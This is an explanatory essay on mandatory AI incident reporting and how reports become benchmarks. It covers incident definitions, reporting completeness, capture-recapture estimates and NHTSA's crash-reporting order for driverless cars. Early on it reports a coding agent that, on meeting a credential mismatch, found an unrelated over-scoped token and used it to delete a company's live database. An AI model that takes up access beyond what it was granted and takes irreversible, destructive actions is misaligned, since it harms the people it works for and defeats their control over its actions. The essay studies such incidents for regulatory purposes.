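# Mandatory AI incident reporting as a source of shared benchmarks and good practice

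## How an incident report can become a benchmark

AI incident reporting means telling an outside body, usually a government agency, about events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Aviation, nuclear power and healthcare have long had such reporting, but for AI it is recent and covers little. A large part of its appeal is that lawmakers can make it compulsory before they know what good performance looks like or have decided how safe an AI system has to be. The hope is that the reported facts will add up to a benchmark, a shared point of comparison that lets an organisation measure itself and learn what better performers do. Getting from a single report to a benchmark takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result.

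### A deleted database

In April 2026, an AI coding agent used by PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, deleted the company's live database. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that issues commands by itself over many steps. This one ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a practice copy of the real systems, when a credential did not match. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave authority over the whole account.

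An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) from the OECD, which gathers news reports of AI harm. In Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately and customers could not undo them. Railway recovered the data and then applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

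A developer is the organisation that builds an AI system or model (a "provider" in EU law), and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. Anthropic and the maker of Cursor are developers here, and PocketOS is the deployer. Railway is arguably neither, but it had the remedy, so a law addressed only to developers and deployers could miss the most useful source of information. Definitions of "deployer" also vary. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) follows the EU definitions and leaves out people who use AI privately. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, uses the term more broadly. In one case it lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited an AI system there as deployers.

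### What goes into the count

The OECD reserves the term "AI incident" for events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* calls an event where harm was only possible a "hazard". The AI Incident Database also includes near harm, and it includes allegations because its editors do not rule on whether each claim is true.

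PocketOS meets both definitions, but they differ on near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. The database includes this as a near harm, while the OECD counts it only as a hazard. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the database usually excludes the event because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

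In *AI Incidents*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2025) describe a near miss as an event in which chance or some intervention prevented harm. Their example is a driverless car that runs a stop sign at an empty crossing. The description is broad enough to cover both robots. Dixon and Frase want mandatory reporting to include near misses, partly because such events can reveal what stopped the harm. By that reasoning, the robot that switched itself off is the more valuable case because it is evidence of a precaution that works, but it is also the one the database tends to exclude.

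This choice affects how many events are recorded. In an early coding exercise on 100 events from the AI Incident Database, the coders marked 41 as harm caused and 15 as near misses, and could not tell for the other 44. A harm-only rule would therefore have kept between 41 and 85 of the 100. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) also describes a backlog of submissions about risks that had not yet turned into an event. Reporting laws use a narrower definition than either body, covering only "serious" or "critical" events.

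### Reports first, standards later

A reporting duty requires an organisation to tell an authority about certain events, while a safety standard requires it to build, test or run its systems in a certain way. If only a reporting duty had applied, PocketOS would have had to report the deletion. But it would not have broken any rule by keeping a token with unrestricted access on a laptop, and Railway would not have broken any by letting programs delete data immediately.

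Reporting "before binding rules apply" may mean that organisations must already report while no standard exists for them to meet. Authorities can then use the real data they collect to write the standard. The phrase may also mean that a legislature has passed a reporting law that has not yet taken effect. As of December 2026, this is true of New York's law on the most advanced AI models, whose reporting duty begins in 2027 (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). Such a law yields no compulsory data until it takes effect, but the interval gives the authority time to settle its reporting form and definitions, and firms time to start keeping the logs needed for a first-year baseline.

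### From detection to a pool of reports

An incident has to be detected before it can be reported. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. In the paper, "incident" means a service failure, such as slow responses, a failed deployment or bad output, so most of these events would never reach a regulator. Engineers and customers raised 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Automated monitors raised the rest. Many of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of software. Monitors can easily measure response times, but it often takes a user to recognize a wrong answer.

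On those proportions, a firm that reported only what its monitors caught would report less than 62% of the failures it knew about. The 38.3% is a share of incidents that someone noticed, so it leaves out failures that nobody noticed. The PocketOS deletion was an ordinary authenticated command, and it is hard to see what would have set off an alarm at Railway. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) adds that the signs of one incident are often spread across the developer, the cloud host and the firms that build on the model. It also finds no widely adopted system for catching near misses in AI, though mature high-risk industries treat this as a normal part of detection.

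Dixon and Frase compared existing AI incident databases with reporting schemes in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity, and proposed nine components that a compulsory report should contain. Public sources supply most of these for the PocketOS case.

| Component | What the reporter gives | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss | Incident |
| Type of harm | One or more of seven kinds, among them physical, financial and psychological | Financial |
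| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors and other factors, kept apart | Agent deleted a live volume; token with too much authority; no delay on deletion |
| Severity factors | Remediability, level, distribution, exposed population, duration, optionality, frequency | 30-hour outage; data recovered later |
| Technical information | Documents describing the system, the model and the data | Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor |
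| Context and circumstances | Purpose, sector, dates, location, reporter, existing safeguards | Routine task in a staging environment, 24 April 2026 |
| Entities and individuals | Organisations involved and people affected | PocketOS, Anthropic, Cursor, Railway; car-rental businesses |
| Incident response | Mitigation, termination and so on | Data recovery; 48-hour delay on all deletions |
| Ethical impact | An assessment with a UNESCO or OECD tool | Needs separate work |

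Nobody can fill in some of these boxes on the first day. According to the OECD's entry on PocketOS, which was compiled from early news, the agent wiped all the backups and caused significant data loss. Abdelwahab later said that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable and that the customer got everything back, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported. An authority that coded the severity from the first version and never revised it would carry the mistake into its later statistics. For this sort of reason, Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to investigate after the report comes in.

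The next step is classification, where the reporter's interests start to matter. Amazon's cloud business suffered a 13-hour disruption to a cost-management service in December 2025, after its coding agent, Kiro, had made changes to live systems. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) treats the agent's actions as central. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and insisted, in a statement quoted in ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Atherton and McGregor's test for their database is whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. Amazon's explanation implies that it would have, and if a form lets the reporter decide this, the event is left out of the AI statistics. PocketOS could have made a similar argument about its token. Dixon and Frase's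 separate entries for technical and other factors are a decent safeguard, because a reporter can record both the agent's action and the bad permission without having to choose between them.

The last step is pooling, which means combining reports from many organisations and counting each event once. Allmendinger and colleagues pooled three public databases and identified 9,001 incidents. They joined records that shared an identifier or a news article, grouped those with similar dates and wording, and had a language model judge whether two records described the same event. They kept doubtful cases separate because they reasoned that a leftover duplicate does less damage than a merger that removes a real incident.

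Cleaning up search results can change an incident count greatly. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, among users in the United States. The search returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

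Public collections of this kind draw more on journalism than on reports from the companies involved. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the company had reported the event in 33 cases (1.7%). Those filings exist to inform investors, so the low figure does not prove concealment, but it does suggest that accounts from inside companies will be scarce without a specific duty to report incidents.

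### Rates, tests and precautions

Wei and Heim (2025) observe in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that insurers can use a pool of incidents to price policies and researchers can search it for new risks. An organisation that wants to know how it is doing and how to improve can use the pool to get a comparison rate, a test set, or evidence for good practice, each of which requires different data.

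A comparison rate is the number of incidents per unit of use. Calculating it requires a count of incidents under one definition and the exposure, which is the amount of use behind that count. The self-harm study shows why exposure matters. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. Bad responses grew by two-thirds while the rate fell from 60% to about 33%, so anyone looking at the count alone would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation. These numbers are rough, because the researchers applied OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot on the market, and their own simulation gave only a 59% probability to the combination of rising use and a falling rate.

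The CSET list doesn't include exposure, meaning how much a system is used. Its closest item, "exposed population size", describes the severity of a single event, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate an incident rate. Deployers would have to file a separate return on how much they use the system, even in years when nothing goes wrong. They would also have to agree on a unit. For a driverless car, the mile is an obvious candidate. A coding agent may spend a working day on one task or finish 500 small ones, so the deployer with the lower incident rate per task could have the higher rate per hour. The kind of use also matters, because a firm that lets agents work on live databases will have more incidents than one that has them draft emails, however careful it is.

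A test set is a fixed collection of situations used to test and score AI systems. Building one from incident reports requires enough detail to recreate each situation: the instruction, the agent's tools and permissions, the model version and the obstacle it met. It doesn't require exposure data. One could recreate the PocketOS incident in a sandbox with a mismatched credential, a powerful token in the wrong file and access to a delete command, then see which agents stop and ask. The bare entry "agent deleted database" is enough to count the incident, but not to recreate it.

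Good practice here means a precaution that evidence from incidents supports and that others can copy. The report has to give the cause and the remedy, and somebody has to check later whether the remedy worked. Railway's 48-hour delay is a promising candidate, and any hosting company can already copy it, but one event cannot show that it works. Better evidence would be several near misses in which the delay saved somebody's data, or fewer losses at hosts with the delay than at hosts without it.

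Railway was not legally required to explain the incident, but it published an account within days because the story was all over the internet. A reporting duty would also capture incidents that do not go viral, and would collect the same facts in the same form each time. CSET found in earlier work that voluntary reporting in healthcare had left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare.

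The three uses also require different ways of counting incidents. If one fault in an agent wipes ten customers' databases, a comparison rate has to include ten events, while a test set needs the scenario only once. Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat repeats among the field's unsolved problems. An authority can allow for both ways of counting by storing every occurrence with a label for the shared cause.

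### When the worse performer looks better

Suppose the definitions agree and every deployer has declared its exposure. A comparison rate can still mislead, because organisations differ in how much of what happens they report. Reporting completeness is the share of reportable events that actually reach the authority; in disease surveillance, *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* calculates the same quantity as reported cases divided by the estimated true number. It follows that

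reported rate = true rate × reporting completeness

Take two invented deployers of the same system.

| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 40 | 10 |
| Uses | 2 million | 1 million |
| Reported rate, per million uses | 20 | 10 |
| Reporting completeness | 80% | 20% |
| True number of events | 50 | 50 |
| True rate, per million uses | 25 | 50 |

B's true incident rate is twice A's, but its reported rate is half of A's because A's reporting is four times as complete. Comparing reported rates alone would therefore make B look safer.

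The same formula can make an honest firm look worse. If B improves its detection and starts to report 80% of its events, its reported rate rises from 10 to 40 per million even though its true rate hasn't changed, and it would drop in a league table. Low completeness distorts a trend little as long as it stays steady. If B keeps reporting 20% of its events and halves its true rate, its reported rate also halves, from 10 to 5. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they prefer changes over time to absolute levels, but it doesn't hold in the first years of a new duty, when completeness is bound to change as firms learn to report.

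### Estimating what nobody reported

Correcting a reported rate requires knowing what share of events was reported, but nobody has a list of the unreported ones. Epidemiologists estimate that share by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose a regulator holds 60 reports from an industry, insurers hold 50 claims for the same kind of event, and 30 events appear on both lists. The regulator has 30 of the insurers' 50 events, or 60%. If the insurers' list is a fair sample of all events, the regulator should also have about 60% of the total, which would then be about 100. The general formula, as *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets it out, multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the number of events on both, which here gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two lists together contain 80 different events, so about 20 are on neither.

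The calculation's weak point is its assumption of a fair sample. The two lists must be independent, meaning that an event's presence on one makes it neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Lists often aren't independent because the same people contribute to both. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of notification in Belgium, took its second list from microbiologists who were also legally required to report cases. The French review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* suggests that hospital records may have the same problem, since the doctors who code a diagnosis often also notify the other registers.

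With AI incidents, publicity would increase the overlap between the two lists, because an outage that makes the news prompts the deployer to file a report and customers to file claims, while a quiet failure prompts neither. If the true total in the example were 150, independent lists of 60 and 50 would share about 20 events. If publicity raises the overlap to 30, the formula still returns 100, and the regulator believes it has 60% of events when it has 40%. The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap shrinks when firms don't report incidents for which a customer has already filed a claim.

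By this standard the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would be a poor pair, since both depend heavily on news coverage. At best they could estimate how many incidents journalists can find. It can also be hard to tell whether two records describe the same incident. The two sources date the PocketOS event three days apart, a discrepancy that would make a less famous incident harder to match. The French study of homeless deaths could hardly check its matches because one of its databases was strictly anonymous. Confidential incident reports would raise the same problem unless all reports of the same event carried the same reference number.

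A third list lets analysts check whether the first two are dependent. The French review strongly recommends using at least three lists but found only one study that had done so. The gaps can be very large. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports in the United States, cites earlier research in which about two-thirds of road-crash injuries in Queensland had no matching police record.

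That study had a single source, so it compared its count with an outside expectation and audited some of the records its method had not flagged. A regulator could audit a deployer's logs in a similar way, but a plain random sample would have to be very large to catch rare events. Deployer B has 40 unreported events in a million uses, so an inspector would have to read about 25,000 logs to expect to find one. The inspector would do better to sample sessions where trouble is likely, such as those in which an agent issued a delete command. If B had 2,000 such sessions without a report and all 40 missing events were among them, a random 500 would turn up about ten.

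## Driverless cars: crash reports before safety standards

Since June 2021, companies that build or operate self-driving cars in the United States have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. There was no federal standard then for how well such a car had to drive, and as of December 2026 there still isn't one. NHTSA has collected more than five years of reports without a standard, and outside researchers have used some of them to calculate a comparison rate.

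### Who reports what

The duty to report crashes comes from Standing General Order 2021-01. Existing vehicle safety law let NHTSA demand reports from anyone, so the agency didn't need a new statute. It served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Only listed companies have to report, and the list now has 106 names, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of driving software.

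The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact, so it still counts if the system hands back control at the last moment. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025.

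| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, air bag deployment, or collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Tow-away, with none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
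| Damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of a crash, whether from the car's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. It has to report allegations without waiting to verify them. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

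NHTSA publishes the reports every month as spreadsheets, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. They include the company, the vehicle model, the month, the road conditions, what the car collided with and a written narrative. The agency also gives each crash an incident number, so readers can match reports of the same crash from different companies. Jang (2026) checked the matching by hand in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* and found only five remaining pairs of duplicates among 2,668 incidents.

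### Three amendments and no driving standard

NHTSA has amended the order three times, mostly to relax its reporting requirements. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive changes, so companies still had one day to report any crash that involved a death, a hospital trip, a vulnerable road user, a tow truck or an air bag deployment. The second, in force from May 2023, introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

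The third amendment removed the one-day deadline. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency's own follow-up often didn't start for several days, and that most companies contacted it directly about noteworthy crashes anyway.

Two other changes in the third amendment matter more for a benchmark. Companies no longer have to report minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the self-driving car, so the number of reports should drop after June 2025 even if crashes are just as frequent. Companies also no longer file a monthly return when they have nothing to report, so an outsider can't tell a month without reportable crashes from one in which a company failed to report them. The monthly return would also have been the natural place to ask for miles driven.

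The third version of the order runs until April 2028. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, reports that the agency considered fourteen public comments, left the text unchanged, and asked the White House budget office to approve another three years of data collection. The agency also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Reports have kept coming in, and Jang's data include crashes as late as August 2026.

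A standard for driving is further off. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency will first ask for comments on the "behavioral competencies" an automated vehicle should have, with tests to measure them, and that it wants final rules before President Trump's term ends. Its proposals so far cover equipment. *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would adapt an existing standard to vehicles that drive themselves, and Carter's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (2026) describes more equipment rules proposed in October.

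### How 736 crashes became a rate

Self-driving companies have to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police, so raw counts of the companies' reports aren't comparable to police statistics on human drivers.

*Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study by Eric Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, deals with this by filtering the reports. The study started with 736 public-road crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which the automation was engaged, then applied a common-sense standard to select those serious enough for a police report. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, only 22% qualified: 89 involving Waymo vehicles, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. A human was supervising in 25 of the Waymo crashes, which left 64 in fully driverless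 operation.

With the mileage and human crash counts in Collision Repair Mag, the rest is division:

- Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 50 million miles = 1.28 per million miles
- Human drivers: 900,509 crashes ÷ 222 billion miles = 4.06 per million miles
- Comparison: 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32, so Waymo's rate is 68% lower

These match the two rates that Smart Cities Dive reported from the study. Sixty-four is a fairly small count, so chance could have pushed it up or down. If the crashes are independent, a 95% interval for the underlying count runs from about 49 to 82, which puts Waymo's crash rate between 60% and 76% below that of human drivers. That interval treats the human rate as exact, which is reasonable because it is based on 900,509 crashes.

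The filter depends on judgement, which adds to the error from chance. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to the narratives and compared the results with the form's other fields. The language model classed 17.9% of air-bag crashes as too minor for the police because their narratives didn't mention the air bag. A filter that relies on narratives will therefore miss some serious crashes. Still, the gap with human drivers would disappear only if the IIHS team had missed about 140 driverless Waymo crashes, more than twice the number it counted.

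The human crash rate has an error in the other direction, because it is based on the 900,509 crashes that police recorded, and people don't report every crash they should. If police records held 70% of the crashes that should be reported, dividing the reported rate by 0.7 would raise the human rate to 5.8, and Waymo's would then be 78% lower.

The comparison with human drivers also depends on location. The human baseline covers the same four areas and years, and it leaves out freeways because Waymo didn't use them in that period. According to a breakdown in Collision Repair Mag, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, but Waymo drove only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so the Austin result means very little. The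 spread among the larger cities matters more. The human figure of 4.06 pools all the miles, so it weights each city by its human traffic, which may not match where Waymo drives. A company that operates only in San Francisco should therefore use the human rate for that city.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is the latest peer-reviewed study from Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Kusano and colleagues built the human baseline from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes, and divided the crashes into eleven types. According to Jang's summary, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury were also significantly rarer.

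An earlier study by the group, covering 7.1 million miles, had corrected for vehicle type, road type and underreporting. It found that driverless cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury.

Waymo has an interest in these results. IIHS doesn't, so its similar finding is valuable, but it still took both the crash reports and the mileage from Waymo. Insurance claims are a better check on the crash count because the other party can make a claim whether or not Waymo files a report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, with the mileage again supplied by Waymo. The study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the overall driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared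 with drivers of newer cars with modern safety features.

### What happens without the miles

IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise, Zoox or any other company except Waymo, because only Waymo had published enough mileage data. If Zoox's cars had driven 10 million miles, their ten crashes would give a rate of 1 per million miles, which is lower than Waymo's. If they had driven only 1 million miles, the rate would be 10 per million, more than twice the human average.

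The order has never required companies to report their mileage or fleet size. Several public comments in 2026 asked for changes to the reporting requirements, and NHTSA answered that the order is an early-warning mechanism for defects, not a way to produce "apples-to-apples" scorecards. Adding mileage would change the order's focus and reporting burden, and the agency can request mileage in an investigation.

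That answer is fair for finding defects, because five crashes with the same odd cause are worth investigating whatever the mileage. The argument about burden is weaker, at least for robotaxis. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report crashes of automated driving systems, and it estimates that the whole scheme takes 19,208 hours of work a year, at a labour cost of about $2.4 million. If each of the 67 spent two hours a month on a mileage return, that would add 1,608 hours a year, or roughly 8%. Mileage is harder to report for Level 2 cars, because private owners drive them and the manufacturer may not know when the system is on.

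Researchers who want a rate for the whole industry have to estimate the missing miles. Mengesha and colleagues took Waymo's total of about 170 million miles by the end of 2025 and scaled it up using Waymo's market share. They used the average of two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%. This gave 187 million miles for the industry in 2025, up from 57 million in 2024. By this estimate, the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

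The 2025 rate depends heavily on the market share used. It would be about 7.4 with a 68% share and about 4.3 with 49%. Both are below 9.4, so the rate seems to have fallen in either case. But the 2025 amendment removed a class of minor crashes from the reporting rules halfway through that year, which may explain some of the fall.

Jang avoids the problem by looking at what types of crashes self-driving cars have, which doesn't require mileage data. The study compares 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, covering every company that filed reports, with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of self-driving crashes than of human drivers' crashes, at 23% to 46% of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 19% to 56%. The ranges reflect different definitions of a reportable crash. A company can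 use this comparison to see which situations give its cars relatively more trouble, but not whether they crash too often.

Rear-end crashes can be used to calculate something closer to a crash rate. The number of times other drivers rear-end a group of cars roughly indicates how much that group is on the road, so it can be compared with the number of times the group rear-ends others. The ratio of the second number to the first is 1 for human drivers and was 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23) for driverless cars in the more serious crashes.

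The method would overstate the safety of a car that brakes abruptly and so gets hit more often by others. The IIHS study can be used to check the result because it had mileage data. It found that Waymo's rate of rear-ending another vehicle was 91% below that of human drivers, and that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones. Dividing the two relative rates, 0.09 by 0.60, gives 0.15, which is close to Jang's figure. It is encouraging that a method without mileage data comes so close to one with it, although both studies draw on the same reports.

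Jang also found that companies fill in the same form differently. For a trip without a driver, Waymo enters "None" as the operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who filtered the 2021 to 2024 reports for "None" would have found 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies combined.

Towing data can also mislead. In 791 crashes only the self-driving car was towed, and in 159 the other vehicle was. Fleet operators collect any car that can't resume driving by itself, however light the damage, so a tow-away is a weaker sign of a severe crash for a robotaxi than for a private car. A regulator could fix the first problem with a clearer instruction, but the towing problem needs a different measure of severity.

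### Counting takeovers in California

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report the miles they drove and their disengagements, the occasions when the system switched off or the human safety driver took over. Disengagements were a poor count to set against the miles, though miles per disengagement seems to offer an easy way to rank companies. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Waymo went from about 30,000 miles per disengagement to about 60,000 over four years.

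A disengagement is often a precaution. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even though the second company's cars may be more dangerous. Empty suburban roads also produce fewer takeovers than a city centre. A company could therefore improve its score by changing its instructions or routes without changing its software. The measure also doesn't work for cars without a safety driver, because there is nobody to take over.

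*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* tries to estimate accident risk from disengagements. It equates one disengagement per 60,000 miles with one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles, which assumes that between one in 12 and one in 50 takeovers would otherwise have ended in a crash. The fourfold range comes entirely from not knowing what would have happened if the human had done nothing, which the disengagement count can't show.

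California now requires operators to report incidents and miles travelled to state regulators, as Virginia's transport department (VDOT) told NHTSA in 2026. Regulators need both to calculate a crash rate. VDOT also warned that if the federal requirements shrink, more states may start their own programmes, and companies would then have to report under several definitions.

### A report that left out the worst part

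On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA the next day but left out the dragging, both then and in its follow-up report.

California accused Cruise of lying about its footage of the crash and suspended its operations, according to a news headline cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in 2024 for the incomplete reports, and California's utilities commission fined it $112,500. In an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

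The fines were small compared with the order's maximum of about $139 million, and small for General Motors. Losing permission to operate did far more damage. A regulator that could not suspend a company would have had to rely on the fines alone.

The Cruise report was good enough for calculating a comparison rate, because the crash was counted. But anyone trying to learn from the report would have missed the most important fact. The first impact was hard to avoid, but pulling over with a person under the car was a software fault that other developers could check for in their own systems. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behave after a collision. Measuring completeness as the share of events reported doesn't detect this kind of omission.

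Companies can also fail to report crashes because they don't know about them. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of one from social media two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators called. It collected data from its cars, but had not designed its data collection to detect crashes. A manufacturer with better data will therefore report more crashes than one with worse data, as NHTSA warns.

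Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their cars to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA kept the existing definition of "notice", replying that it already covers information from any source. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that isn't looking for crashes may have no information about them.

### Withheld narratives

A company may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. To withhold text from the narrative, the company must bracket the passage and send a supporting request to NHTSA's lawyers. The public version shows a redaction mark until the agency rules on the claim.

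Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that an account of a crash on a public road should rarely be one. NHTSA replied that federal law bars it from releasing valid business secrets and that it would keep reviewing what companies mark as confidential.

In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe three fatal crashes disclosed in NHTSA's records and ask how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted files.

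Arguments over confidentiality apply to any reporting scheme, but in this one redaction also damages the statistics. IIHS needed the narratives to narrow 736 crashes to the 159 that were comparable with police records. If every company had withheld them, IIHS could not have calculated the 68% figure. The order allows a company to redact everything and publish no mileage, which makes the company nearly impossible to compare.

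Even complete narratives would have limits, because the company writes them. Jang found 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle. From the narratives alone, the language model identified only seven of them, even though it was instructed to ignore the wording and look at the points of contact. Fixed fields, such as the location of the damage, give a company less room to shape the account, and it can't claim that they're confidential.

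The number of reports is also becoming a problem. The IIHS researchers called their method of coding narratives unsustainable as fleets grow. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports of automated-driving crashes a year, more than seven times the number in the IIHS study. Language models can do much of the reading, but Jang's model identified the crash type correctly only 74% of the time.

### Did the reports change anything?

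NHTSA says that reports on Level 2 systems have informed "numerous" investigations. It also revised the order in 2025 to focus on the kinds of report that had been most useful, so it has at least learned which reports to ask for. It is harder to show that a particular report led to a particular fix.

In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai's openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured eleven (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The company is on the order's list, and the reports are meant to reveal clusters like this. But NHTSA also uses complaints, police reports and the news, any of which could have prompted the investigation.

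The same goes for recalls, which for a self-driving car usually mean a software update. Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 after minor collisions, and Zoox issued a software recall that month after a crash in Las Vegas. Companies have to report crashes like these, but Waymo and Zoox would have known about them from their own data anyway, and the law already required them to fix safety defects. The reports made it harder for the companies to do nothing, because NHTSA had the same facts, but there is no comparison group of companies without a reporting duty to show how much difference the reports made.

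The problems that worried NHTSA most in 2026 make a weaker case for the order. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses. In July, NHTSA told the industry to deal with what it called a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

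The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so no report is required when a car passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone or blocks a fire engine. The same month, Morrison presented the planned driving standards as a way to address the industry's mishaps. Yet when commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to collect reports of near misses, it declined because of the extra burden.

So the first federal standards for automated driving may draw a good deal on events that companies never had to report. If regulators want to use incident data to decide what a standard should contain, this is a strong argument for requiring companies to report near misses too, or at least a short list of easily recognised dangerous events, such as passing a stopped school bus.

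The standards could also lead NHTSA to collect the mileage data that the order lacks. The planned rule's entry in the federal regulatory agenda, published by the White House budget office (OMB), includes metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes". The simplest such metric is a crash rate, which NHTSA would need mileage data to calculate.

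## Aviation: protected reports and pooled airline data

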